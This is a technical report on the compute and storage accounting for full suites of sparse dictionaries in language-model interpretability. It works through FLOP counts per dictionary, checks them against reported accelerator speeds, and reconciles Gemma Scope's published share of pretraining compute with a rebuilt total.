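# Compute and storage accounting for sparse dictionaries that cover a whole language model

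## What a full suite of sparse dictionaries is and what has to be paid for

A sparse dictionary is a small neural network that rebuilds a language model's activation vector from a few entries of a large learned list. Activation vectors are the lists of numbers a model computes as it turns input text into output text. The most common kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers use these dictionaries in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. Each dictionary covers one point in one layer, so covering a whole model takes hundreds of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* announcement (2024) put the compute for its dictionaries on two Gemma 2 models at about 15% of the training compute of the larger model, with about 20 pebibytes of activations saved to disk.

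### Layers, sites and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers, where d is the model width (4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a step that turns tokens into vectors, a stack of blocks (the model's layers), and a last step that turns the final vectors into predictions of the next token.

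Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: it takes something from the vectors of earlier tokens and writes it to the current one. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so that, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

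h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ)

The residual stream at any depth is the token's original vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

A site is a point inside a layer where a researcher reads activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. It takes the attention output before attention's final linear step, with the heads' outputs concatenated, so the vector at that site may differ in length from the residual stream. In the formulas that follow, d is the length of the dictionary's input vector.

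### How a dictionary encodes and decodes

The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions share entries. Barez and colleagues point out that this remains a hypothesis for large models, and that dictionaries can find interpretable directions even without superposition. A dictionary requires the same compute and storage whether or not the hypothesis is correct.

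A sparse autoencoder processes an activation vector x in two steps:

f = σ(M_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = M_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. M_enc is a matrix with W rows and d columns and b_enc is a list of W constants, so the calculation produces W numbers, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder. M_dec has d rows and W columns; multiplying it by f picks out the columns that go with the nonzero entries, scales each by its entry and adds them up. With the constants b_dec added, the result x̂ is the rebuilt vector. (Papers usually write the matrices with a W too; here W is only the dictionary width.)

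A latent is one of the W entries of the dictionary. Its encoder direction, a row of M_enc, detects it, and its decoder direction, a column of M_dec, writes it back. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because "feature" also refers to the concepts that the model itself supposedly represents, which a dictionary may or may not have found. The ratio W/d is the expansion factor, E. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of two sizes for Llama-3.1-8B in *Llama Scope*. In the smaller size, d is 4,096, E is 8 and W is 32,768. Training allows 50 active latents per token, about 0.15% of the dictionary. Its two matrices hold 2 × W × d numbers, or about 268 million.

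Training adjusts the matrices and constants so that x̂ comes close to x while few latents are active. Shu and colleagues note that without the limit on active latents, the network could reconstruct its input without disentangling anything. A TopK autoencoder imposes the limit by keeping the K largest entries of f and discarding the rest. A JumpReLU autoencoder, the kind in Gemma Scope, zeroes each entry below a threshold learned for that latent, and its training objective penalises the number of entries that remain. In both designs, the developer aims for some number of active latents per token, called the sparsity setting. A lower target gives shorter descriptions but worse reconstructions. Because there is no settled measure of which dictionary is best, suites often include several that differ only in this setting.

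A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an autoencoder, but it predicts the output vector of an MLP from the MLP's input vector instead of reconstructing the input. "Sparse dictionary" covers both.

### Why one layer is not enough

Some work doesn't need dictionaries at every layer. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post on Google DeepMind's release, recommends residual-stream dictionaries at a subset of layers for steering a model or finding latents connected to a behavioural trait. Early work on large proprietary models also covered only one layer per model. He et al. list a middle layer for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and a layer five-sixths of the way through for OpenAI's GPT-4.

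Tracing a computation is harder. Suppose a latent in the residual stream after layer 20 is active and a researcher wants to know why. The stream at that point is the sum of the token's original vector, twenty attention outputs and twenty MLP outputs. The layer-20 dictionary lists what is in that sum, but not which component added it or what that component was responding to. To describe the intermediate steps as latents too, the researcher needs latents for those steps, because the layer-20 dictionary was trained on layer-20 activations, not on the output of, for example, the layer-7 MLP.

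*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the procedure with transcoders. For a given prompt, it replaces every MLP in the model with its transcoder and adds an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The patched model then behaves exactly like the original on that prompt. The method then freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps. This makes the connections between latents linear, so the researcher can calculate how much each latent contributed to each later one. If a layer has no transcoder, its MLP appears in the resulting graph of contributions only as an error term, with no latents to interpret.

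In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did similar tracing with autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. They said that training the dictionaries was the main bottleneck to doing the same on larger models. Lieberum and colleagues built Gemma Scope largely to overcome this bottleneck.

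Some of the dictionaries in a full suite may not be necessary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds the same kind of graph from the MLPs' own neurons, which are already part of the model, and compares neurons and transcoders by how well each substitutes for the full computation. With 10 to 100 units active, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. This is a reason to question whether a suite needs transcoders, but it is less relevant to dictionaries for the residual stream, which has no neurons to use instead.

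### How the count multiplies

A suite is a set of dictionaries that covers every layer of a model at one or more sites. Its size is usually a product:

dictionaries = layers × sites × widths × sparsity settings

Llama Scope is the simplest case. It covers all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries at the three sites above and a transcoder, which counts here as a fourth site. Each site in each layer has dictionaries of two widths, 32,768 and 131,072, at a single sparsity setting of 50. That makes 32 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 256 dictionaries, with about 21 million latents in total.

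The same arithmetic accounts for most of the "more than 400" dictionaries in Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues covered the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B at three sites and two widths, which gives 68 × 3 × 2 = 408. The rest are extra dictionaries at selected layers. The "more than 400" figure counts each combination of model, layer, site and width once. If each sparsity setting is counted separately, the release has over 2,000 dictionaries, so two accurate counts of the same suite can differ by a factor of about five.

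*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) goes further, covering five sizes of Gemma 3. Each layer gets twelve autoencoders (three sites, two widths, two sparsity settings) and eight transcoders (two widths and two sparsity settings, each with and without an extra linear path from input to output). That makes 20 dictionaries per layer before any additions. Each also has a second version, fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned model.

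Multiplying the numbers of layers, widths and sparsity settings sometimes gives the wrong number of dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained residual-stream dictionaries on every layer of seven models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The suite has two widths and two sparsity settings for these two models, but the narrow dictionaries come only with 50 active latents and the wide ones only with 100. Each layer therefore has two dictionaries, not the four that multiplying would give. Counting row by row gives 544 dictionaries for the whole release.

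Dictionaries that span several layers, such as some in Gemma Scope 2, need to be accounted for separately. McDougall and colleagues report that the parameter count of these dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers. Compute grows at the same rate unless the software skips the inactive latents.

### The items on the bill

The costs arise in this order:

1. Running the model. Someone has to feed the model text to get activations to train on. The number of tokens whose activations one dictionary sees is its token budget, T. The model only has to run forwards, and a single run produces the activations for every layer and site.

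2. Storing the activations. A token of text takes 2 bytes, while its activation at one site of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8,000, by He and colleagues' count. They avoided the disk space by generating activations as training needed them, at the price of running the model again for dictionaries of a different width at the same position. Lieberum and colleagues kept an activation store, meaning activations saved to disk so that many dictionaries can train on them. They estimated that 10 to 100 days of storage typically costs at least ten times less than generating the data once more.

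3. Training the dictionaries. Each one works through its whole token budget, forwards and backwards. In Gemma Scope the budget ran from 4 billion tokens for the narrowest dictionaries to 16 billion for the widest.

4. Repeating runs. Developers sweep the sparsity setting, tune other training constants and try different random seeds, and some runs fail. The dictionaries in a release are the ones its developers kept. The discarded runs used compute too.

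5. Keeping the weights. This is a small item by comparison. Google DeepMind (2025) gives over 1 trillion trained parameters for Gemma Scope 2, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, against about 110 petabytes of stored data.

The list leaves out the extra work of finding out what the latents mean. He et al. had GPT-4o describe and score 768 latents. Doing the same for all 21 million in their suite would be a separate, much larger project.

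### FLOP, bytes and the rule of six

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, with a slash, is the speed of a machine.) For the compute that went into training a language model, the standard estimate is

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × pretraining tokens

The six is the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, adds 4 because it does two calculations of about the same size, one for the error signal sent to the previous layer and one for the change to the weights. The rule ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another inside attention, which grows with the length of the text but is normally a modest share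 of the total for a large model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule counts only the parameters that a token passes through.

Pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Producing activations needs only the forward pass, so running 8 billion tokens through the same model takes 2 × (8 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9), or about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is under 0.03% of pretraining compute. Repeating that run for each of a hundred dictionaries brings the total to nearly 3%, so it matters whether the developers kept their activations.

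Google DeepMind reported the storage for Gemma Scope in pebibytes (PiB) and for Gemma Scope 2 in petabytes (PB). A petabyte is 10^15 bytes, and a pebibyte is 2^50 bytes, about 12.6% more. Gemma Scope's 20 PiB is about 22.5 PB, so Gemma Scope 2's 110 PB is about 4.9 times as much. Dividing 110 by 20 without converting the units gives 5.5.

The compute ratio is the training compute of a suite divided by the pretraining compute of the model it covers. Google DeepMind's figure for its suite is 15%, and Llama Scope has no published figure. A reader can estimate the training compute of either suite, and judge whether a published figure is believable, from the model's parameter count, pretraining tokens, layers and width, and a table of the dictionaries with their token budgets.

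## Counting the compute to train one dictionary

A dictionary's two matrices hold 2dW weights between them, and its W + d constants hardly matter. The rule of six for pretraining compute therefore gives a first estimate here too:

dictionary training compute per token ≈ 6 × 2dW = 12dW

Gemma Scope has residual-stream dictionaries of two sizes at every layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the wider size has 131,072 latents. The model width is 3,584, according to *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024). For a dictionary of the wider size, the formula gives 5.6 billion FLOP per token, or 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP for 8 billion tokens.

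A developer could legitimately report a much smaller number for the same dictionary. The rule of six suits deep networks, but a dictionary has only two layers. Software can also skip most of the arithmetic for inactive latents.

### The six matrix products

For each matrix, the six FLOP per weight come from three products that take 2 FLOP per weight each: the forward pass, the gradient for the weights (the direction in which to change them) and the gradient for the matrix's input. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, the input gradient only carries the error signal to earlier layers.

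Dictionary training doesn't change the language model's weights, so the encoder has no earlier layer to train and one of the six products isn't needed. In the table, K is the number of latents active for a token.

| Matrix product | What it is for | Dense FLOP per token | FLOP per token with sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | Scores every latent | 2dW | 2dW |
| Decoder, forward | Rebuilds the activation vector | 2dW | 2dK |
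| Decoder gradient | Changes the decoder directions | 2dW | 2dK |
| Latent gradient | Carries the error back to the latents | 2dW | 2dK |
| Encoder gradient | Changes the encoder directions | 2dW | 2dK |
| Input gradient | Would carry the error into the language model | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10dW | 2dW + 8dK |

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reached the same result for networks in general. They found that the backward pass takes as much compute as the forward pass in a network's first layer and twice as much in every later layer. They checked this with a profiler, a tool that counts the operations a program runs, though they warned that it miscounts some of them. As they raised the batch size, the backward-to-forward ratio approached 1:1 for a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer and 2:1 for one with nearly all its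 weights in later layers. A dictionary has half its weights in each of its two layers, so its ratio is 1.5:1, with 4dW for the forward pass and 6dW for the backward pass.

Training sometimes needs the sixth product, the gradient at the encoder's input. Many dictionaries use a pre-encoder bias, which means they subtract the decoder's constants b_dec from the activation vector before encoding it, and learning those constants properly requires this gradient. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope with a pre-encoder bias and folded it into the encoder's constants afterwards. If the software computes the input gradient separately for each token, training the dictionary takes the full 12dW.

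Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reduced this compute in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the work behind OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. Every token in a batch shares the same constants, so they summed the gradients at the latents over the whole batch and multiplied the sum by the encoder weights once. The multiplication then takes 2dW operations per batch instead of per token, which is negligible.

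Updating the weights also takes little compute. Hobbhahn and Sevilla estimate that Adam, the usual update method, uses about 18 FLOP per weight, or 36dW for a whole dictionary. The update happens once per batch, so with Gemma Scope's batches of 4,096 tokens it adds less than 0.01dW per token.

Even so, the simpler convention is common in published accounts. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) counts the backward pass for sparse coding, a related method, as twice the FLOP of the forward pass, and adds small separate terms for the loss and the weight update.

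### What sparse kernels save

A kernel is a routine that carries out one operation on a chip. An ordinary matrix kernel multiplies by every entry, including the zeros. All but K of the decoder's W inputs are zero, so nearly all of the multiplications in the decoder contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues wrote kernels that touch only the active latents, and used them for four of the products above. With these kernels, the decoder adds up K columns instead of W. Only the decoder columns and encoder rows of active latents receive a gradient, so the software computes only those gradients.

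The encoder's forward pass can't shrink in this way, because a TopK dictionary keeps the K highest scores, and finding them requires computing all W. The remaining compute is 2dW + 8dK. In the narrower Llama Scope dictionaries, where K is 50 and W is 32,768, the second term adds only 0.6% to the first.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a theoretical improvement of up to six times, from 12dW to 2dW. Measured from the 10dW count, it is five times. They found that the encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the compute in practice. They also used an extra training objective to revive latents that had stopped activating. It trains a few hundred of these dead latents to reconstruct what the main dictionary missed, and it added about 10% to the compute.

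Later work has found smaller savings. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) merged the error calculation into OpenAI's decoder kernel. For a dictionary with 65,536 latents, this cut the time per training step from 10.5 to 9.9 milliseconds, or about 5%.

For the running example, three developers could report three figures for 8 billion tokens: 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP by the 12dW count, 3.8 × 10^19 by the 10dW count and about 7.5 × 10^18 with sparse kernels. The first two may differ only in how the developers count, since both could be running identical software. The third reflects a real saving in compute, which a developer who used ordinary matrix kernels can't claim.

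Another factor of two comes from the definition of an operation. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the forward pass of a TopK dictionary as d(W + K), counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Under the convention used for language models, they count as two, so the same pass takes 2d(W + K) operations. The published formula also covers only the forward pass, so using it for all of training would underestimate the compute for a densely trained dictionary by a factor of ten or twelve.

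### Utilisation and accelerator-hours

Developers pay for time on accelerators, the GPUs and other chips that do this arithmetic, and no chip runs at its peak speed throughout. The usual measure of how close it comes is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation of a library for training language models, defines it as

utilisation = model FLOP per second ÷ peak FLOP/s of the hardware

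The top line includes only the arithmetic that the model itself requires. If the software throws away intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, the repeated work doesn't count. Turning the definition round gives the conversion from compute to time:

accelerator-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses peak speeds of 312 teraflops (3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s) for Nvidia's A100 and 989.4 teraflops for its H100. At 50% utilisation, the running example's 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP would take about 80 hours on one A100 or 25 hours on one H100.

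Peak throughput alone is a poor guide to running time, because a chip may achieve well under 50% of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the steady state of a language model's pretraining on Nvidia's B300, which has a peak of 2,250 teraflops. Slow starts after restarts reduced the average to 18%. At 21%, a B300 would need about 27 hours to train the example dictionary, slightly longer than an H100 at 50%, although the B300's peak is more than twice as high. This estimate assumes that training a dictionary would achieve the same percentage of peak as training the language model.

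### Testing the count on Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues reported one training speed in enough detail to test these formulas. With a batch size of 4,096, a dictionary with 131K latents took 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, and they put utilisation at about 50.8%. They did not name the model for this example, but Gemma 2 9B is the only model for which they trained dictionaries of this width at every layer and site.

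With d = 3,584, the 12dW count gives

12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 4,096 ≈ 2.31 × 10^13 FLOP per batch

Dividing the 12dW count by 0.045 seconds gives 5.13 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* page lists a peak of 123 teraflops per chip, or 9.84 × 10^14 FLOP/s for eight chips, so the utilisation is 52.1%. The 10dW count gives 43.5%. From these numbers, Lieberum and colleagues appear to have used 12dW.

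The peak itself is less certain than that, however. Google engineers Chao and Saeta (2019), in *Cloud TPU*, gave 420 teraflops for a TPUv3 board. A board holds four chips, according to TOP500's *Google offers glimpse of third generation TPU processor*, which makes 105 teraflops per chip. The lower peak changes which count fits:

| Count | Utilisation at 123 teraflops per chip | Utilisation at 105 teraflops per chip |
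|---|---|---|
| 12dW | 52.1% | 61.1% |
| 10dW | 43.5% | 50.9% |
| 2dW (sparse kernels) | 8.7% | 10.2% |

The closest match to 50.8% is now the 10dW count with the older peak. Rounding in the 45 milliseconds doesn't explain the other candidate's mismatch, because a true time between 44.5 and 45.5 milliseconds would put it between 51.6% and 52.7%. The site is another source of doubt. At the attention output of Gemma 2 9B, the dictionary reads 16 heads of 256 numbers each, so d is 4,096, and the 10dW count with the newer peak gives 49.7%.

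The reported speed therefore rules out the sparse count, which is too low by a factor of five or more, but can't distinguish between the two dense counts, 12dW and 10dW. For comparisons with pretraining, 12dW is more convenient because it applies the same rule to the dictionary and the language model. It may also be correct for Gemma Scope, given the pre-encoder bias. If the true figure is 10dW, using 12dW overestimates the compute by 20%.

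The running time doesn't depend on any of this. A budget of 8 billion tokens is about 1.95 million batches of 4,096. At 45 milliseconds each, they take 24.4 hours on eight chips, or 195 chip-hours.

That time may not fall in proportion to the dictionary's width. A dictionary with 16,384 latents needs an eighth of the arithmetic per batch, but the batch of activations is just as large, about 59 megabytes at the 32-bit precision that Gemma Scope used. Lieberum and colleagues found that for small dictionaries, moving the data onto the chips took longer than the training step. Unless the developers rearrange the work, the chips sit idle while data loads, and the 16,384-latent dictionary takes more than an eighth of the time.

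### The language model's forward pass

The forward pass that produces the activations takes 2N FLOP per token, where N is the language model's parameter count. Gemma 2 9B has 9.24 billion parameters, so its forward pass takes 18.5 billion FLOP per token, 3.3 times as much as training the 131K dictionary on the same token.

The two costs are equal when 12dW = 2N, which gives a break-even width of

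W = N/(6d)

For Gemma 2 9B, this width is 9.24 × 10^9 ÷ (6 × 3,584), or about 430,000 latents. For a single dictionary narrower than this, running the language model takes most of the compute. At 16,384 latents, the forward pass takes 26 times as much compute as training the dictionary. At a little over a million latents, the widest size in Gemma Scope, training the dictionary takes 2.4 times as much compute as the forward pass.

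The break-even width depends on how the developer trains the dictionary. Under the 10dW count, it is N/(5d), or about 516,000 latents. With sparse kernels, it rises to roughly N/d, or 2.6 million, because the kernels cut the dictionary's compute about fivefold while the language model's compute stays the same.

The break-even width also depends on how much of the language model has to run. About 0.92 billion of Gemma 2 9B's parameters belong to the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic. The model uses the same table to predict the next token, but a run that only collects activations can skip that step. Leaving the embedding out of the count lowers the break-even width to about 387,000. A developer who wants only one dictionary, halfway up the model, can stop the run there, which halves that figure.

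The 2N estimate omits the compute for attention comparisons. How To Scale Your Model estimates the ratio of this compute to the rest as roughly the context length divided by 8d, which is under 4% for Gemma 2 9B on texts of 1,024 tokens.

All these widths apply to a dictionary trained alone. In a suite, one forward run can supply the activations for every dictionary. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, write the compute to cover every layer as A + LT, where A is the compute to generate the activations, L is the number of layers and T is the compute to train one dictionary (elsewhere in this report, T is the token budget). Their method trains one dictionary for each group of similar layers. With G groups, the total is A + GT, so grouping reduces the compute for dictionary training but not for the forward run.

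For a suite whose dictionaries differ in size and token budget, the same accounting becomes

suite compute = 2N × (tokens run through the model) + the sum, over all dictionaries, of 12dW × (token budget)

The first term uses the number of tokens that the language model processed. If one dictionary trains on 4 billion tokens and another on 8 billion from the same collection, the model had to process 8 billion tokens, not 12 billion.

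Sharing activations lowers the break-even width. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three sites each, which makes 126 positions. When 126 dictionaries of equal width share one run of the model, training them takes more compute than the forward pass once each has more than about 3,400 latents. That is less than the model width, and dictionaries are normally several times wider than the model, so dictionary training takes nearly all the compute in a full suite with shared activations.

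### Common errors

Training the 131K dictionary alone takes 24.1 billion FLOP per token, including the forward pass. Leaving out the forward pass counts only the dictionary's own 5.6 billion, less than a quarter of the total. For 126 such dictionaries with shared activations, leaving it out lowers the total by only about 2.4%.

If all the dictionaries train on activations from the same forward pass, that pass should be counted once. Training one 131K dictionary at each of the 126 positions takes about 7.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token in total, allowing for the longer vectors at the attention output. Adding a single forward pass raises this to 7.6 × 10^11. Counting 126 forward passes gives 3.1 × 10^12, which is four times too high unless the developers ran the model again for each dictionary.

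Counting only the released dictionaries leaves out the compute used for tuning. Gao and colleagues compared their TopK design with an older one on GPT-2 small. For the older design, they tried four learning rates and five strengths of the sparsity penalty, and each run covered 51.2 billion tokens. Trying every combination takes 20 runs, so counting only the best one misses 95% of the compute. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* gives a total that is more useful for planning a project, about 330 H100 GPU-days for all its experiments, including preliminary research.

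Some sparsity sweeps may be avoidable. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* trains a single dictionary to work at several sparsity settings. Each training step took only 1.3% longer than a step for one setting with the same optimised kernels. If the dictionary is good enough at every setting, it replaces the separate runs for each one.

**Mixing dense and sparse counts.** Converting FLOP to chip-hours requires a utilisation figure based on the same FLOP count. MaxText gives a similar warning about comparing utilisation between programs that count FLOP differently. Converting the example dictionary's sparse count, 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP, at the 52.1% utilisation from the 12dW count gives 33 chip-hours, but the eight chips actually took 195. The ratio of a suite's compute to pretraining compute also depends on the count, and is six times smaller at 2dW per token than at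 12dW for the same suite. Ratios based on different counts are comparable only after conversion to one count.

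## Checking Gemma Scope's published share of pretraining compute

Google DeepMind published two percentages for the compute behind Gemma Scope. In their paper, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that they had used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. In the announcement of 31 July 2024, they gave about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, excluding the compute for generating "distillation labels", the predictions of a larger model that the 9B model learned to imitate.

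Neither text gives a total in FLOP or shows the calculation, but readers can compare the two percentages and use the paper's list of dictionaries to check both.

### Converting the percentages to FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives the first denominator in an appendix. It multiplies 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens and by 6 FLOP to get 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. If Gemma Scope used "over 20%" of that, its total was more than 6.28 × 10^22 FLOP.

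For the second, the Gemma Team's report, *Gemma 2*, gives 9.24 billion parameters and 8 trillion pretraining tokens:

6 × (9.24 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 4.44 × 10^23 FLOP

Fifteen percent of this is 6.65 × 10^22 FLOP, or 21.2% of GPT-3's compute, so the two figures agree. Gemma 2 9B has about a nineteenth of GPT-3's parameters but trained on nearly 27 times as many tokens, so its pretraining took more compute and the same suite is a smaller percentage of it. Lieberum and colleagues kept the 20% figure in the workshop version of the paper, published that November, so it was not an early estimate that the 15% replaced.

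The agreement depends on counting all of the 9B model's parameters. Without the 0.92 billion in the embedding table, the pretraining estimate falls to 4.00 × 10^23 FLOP, and 15% of that is 19.1% of GPT-3's training compute. Including the table is reasonable because Gemma 2 reuses it to predict the next token, which takes a full matrix multiplication.

Performing 6.65 × 10^22 FLOP would take about 290,000 TPUv3 chip-hours, or 33 years on a single chip, at the training speed that Lieberum and colleagues reported for a dictionary with 131,072 latents. The actual time was different because they trained some of the dictionaries, especially the widest, on the newer TPUv5p.

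### Rebuilding the total

The paper's configuration table shows which widths Lieberum and colleagues trained at which layers and sites, and on how many tokens. Most of the suite is the regular grid of 408 dictionaries, with two widths at three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models. The table adds 49 more:

- 26 transcoders, one for each layer of the 2B model
- eight residual-stream dictionaries that fill in the widths between 16,384 and 524,288 at one middle layer of each model, for studying how latents split into more specialised ones as a dictionary widens
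- six dictionaries with 1,048,576 latents, three for each model
- six dictionaries for the instruction-tuned version of the 9B model
- three dictionaries for Gemma 2 27B

Applying the rule of 12dW FLOP per token to each entry gives its training compute. The only complication is the attention output, where the vector in the 9B model has 4,096 entries, as Ji (2024), in *Gemma explained*, confirms from the model's code, against 3,584 at the other two sites. In the 2B model it has 2,048, against 2,304. The largest entry, the 131,072-latent dictionaries on the 9B model, works out as

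12 × 131,072 × (4,096 + 3,584 + 3,584) × 42 layers × (8 × 10^9 tokens) ≈ 5.95 × 10^21 FLOP

The table below does the same for the whole suite, with each dictionary trained once, at a single sparsity setting.

| Model | Latents per dictionary | Position | Tokens | Dictionaries | Training FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16,384 | All layers, three sites | 4 billion | 78 | 1.36 × 10^20 | 1.1% |
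| 2B | 16,384 | All layers, transcoders | 4 billion | 26 | 4.7 × 10^19 | 0.4% |
| 2B | 65,536 | All layers, three sites | 8 billion | 78 | 1.09 × 10^21 | 9.1% |
| 2B | 32,768; 131,072; 262,144; 524,288 | Residual stream, layer 12 | 8 billion | 4 | 2.10 × 10^20 | 1.8% |
| 2B | 1,048,576 | Residual stream, layers 5, 12, 19 | 16 billion | 3 | 1.39 × 10^21 | 11.6% |
| 9B | 16,384 | All layers, three sites | 4 billion | 126 | 3.72 × 10^20 | 3.1% |
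| 9B | 131,072 | All layers, three sites | 8 billion | 126 | 5.95 × 10^21 | 49.7% |
| 9B | 32,768; 65,536; 262,144; 524,288 | Residual stream, layer 20 | 8 billion | 4 | 3.04 × 10^20 | 2.5% |
| 9B | 1,048,576 | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion | 3 | 2.16 × 10^21 | 18.1% |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 16,384 | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 4 billion | 3 | 8.5 × 10^18 | 0.1% |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 131,072 | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 8 billion | 3 | 1.35 × 10^20 | 1.1% |
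| 27B | 131,072 | Residual stream, layers 10, 22, 34 | 8 billion | 3 | 1.74 × 10^20 | 1.5% |
| Total | | | | 457 | 1.20 × 10^22 | 100% |

The total is 2.7% of the 9B model's pretraining compute, less than a fifth of the 15% given in the announcement.

A misread configuration is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the same 457 dictionaries match the paper's other counts. They contain 34.4 million latents (published as "more than 30 million") and about 224 billion matrix weights (published as "hundreds of billions"). The shortcut of using the residual stream's length at every site would lower the estimated compute by only 2%.

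The difference comes mostly from the sparsity settings, which bring the release to over 2,000 dictionaries. Each setting requires a separate full training run. Exactly 2,000 runs spread evenly over 457 dictionaries would average 4.4 each and bring the compute to 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Five runs each would make 2,285, which also fits "over 2,000", and bring the compute to 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

The published figures therefore mix two ways of counting. The counts of 400 dictionaries, 30 million latents and hundreds of billions of weights include each dictionary once, but the compute includes every sparsity setting. Dividing the published compute by the number of dictionaries gives about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP per dictionary, whereas a single training run averages only 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

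### The remaining gap

Running the language models adds a little compute. Each model had to process its text only once, because the activations were saved to disk. The four runs take about 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming 16 billion tokens each for the 2B and 9B models and 8 billion each for the 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B. The 27B model accounts for nearly half of this, and running it over its text takes 2.5 times as much compute as training its three dictionaries once.

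With five sparsity settings, the rebuilt total is then 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 3% below the lower bound from the GPT-3 comparison and 8% below the figure from the 9B comparison. With 4.4 settings, the total is 15% and 20% below them, respectively.

More sparsity settings could account for the rest. Reaching the published range would require a compute-weighted average of between 5.2 and 5.5 settings per dictionary. The weights are public, so anyone can count the settings in individual folders. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository for the 2B model's residual stream, has six versions of the million-latent dictionary at layer 12, with averages from 19 to 207 active latents per token. Google released five versions of the 65,536-latent dictionary at the same layer.

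The mix is similar for the 9B model. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* contains six versions of the 131,072-latent dictionary at layer 36, and its *gemma-scope-9b-pt-mlp* contains at least six of the one at layer 28. There are five versions each of the narrow dictionary at layer 6 in *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att* and the wide dictionary at layer 20 in *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, which covers the instruction-tuned model.

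In these folders, the sixth setting tends to appear where training takes the most compute. Suppose that all the million-latent dictionaries and the 131,072-latent dictionaries at the 9B model's MLP and residual-stream sites had six settings, and that all the others had five. The total, including the language models' forward passes, would be 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 15.4% of the 9B model's pretraining compute and 21.7% of GPT-3's, which fits both published figures and leaves no compute unaccounted for.

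A few folders can't establish that pattern for the whole suite, and folder counts can be misleading. Google warns on the 2B repository's page that some dictionaries appear there twice. The repository also holds experimental dictionaries for token embeddings, which aren't in the configuration table. Layer 20 of the 9B model has the series of intermediate widths, and Google listed at least eight versions of the 131,072-latent dictionary for that layer.

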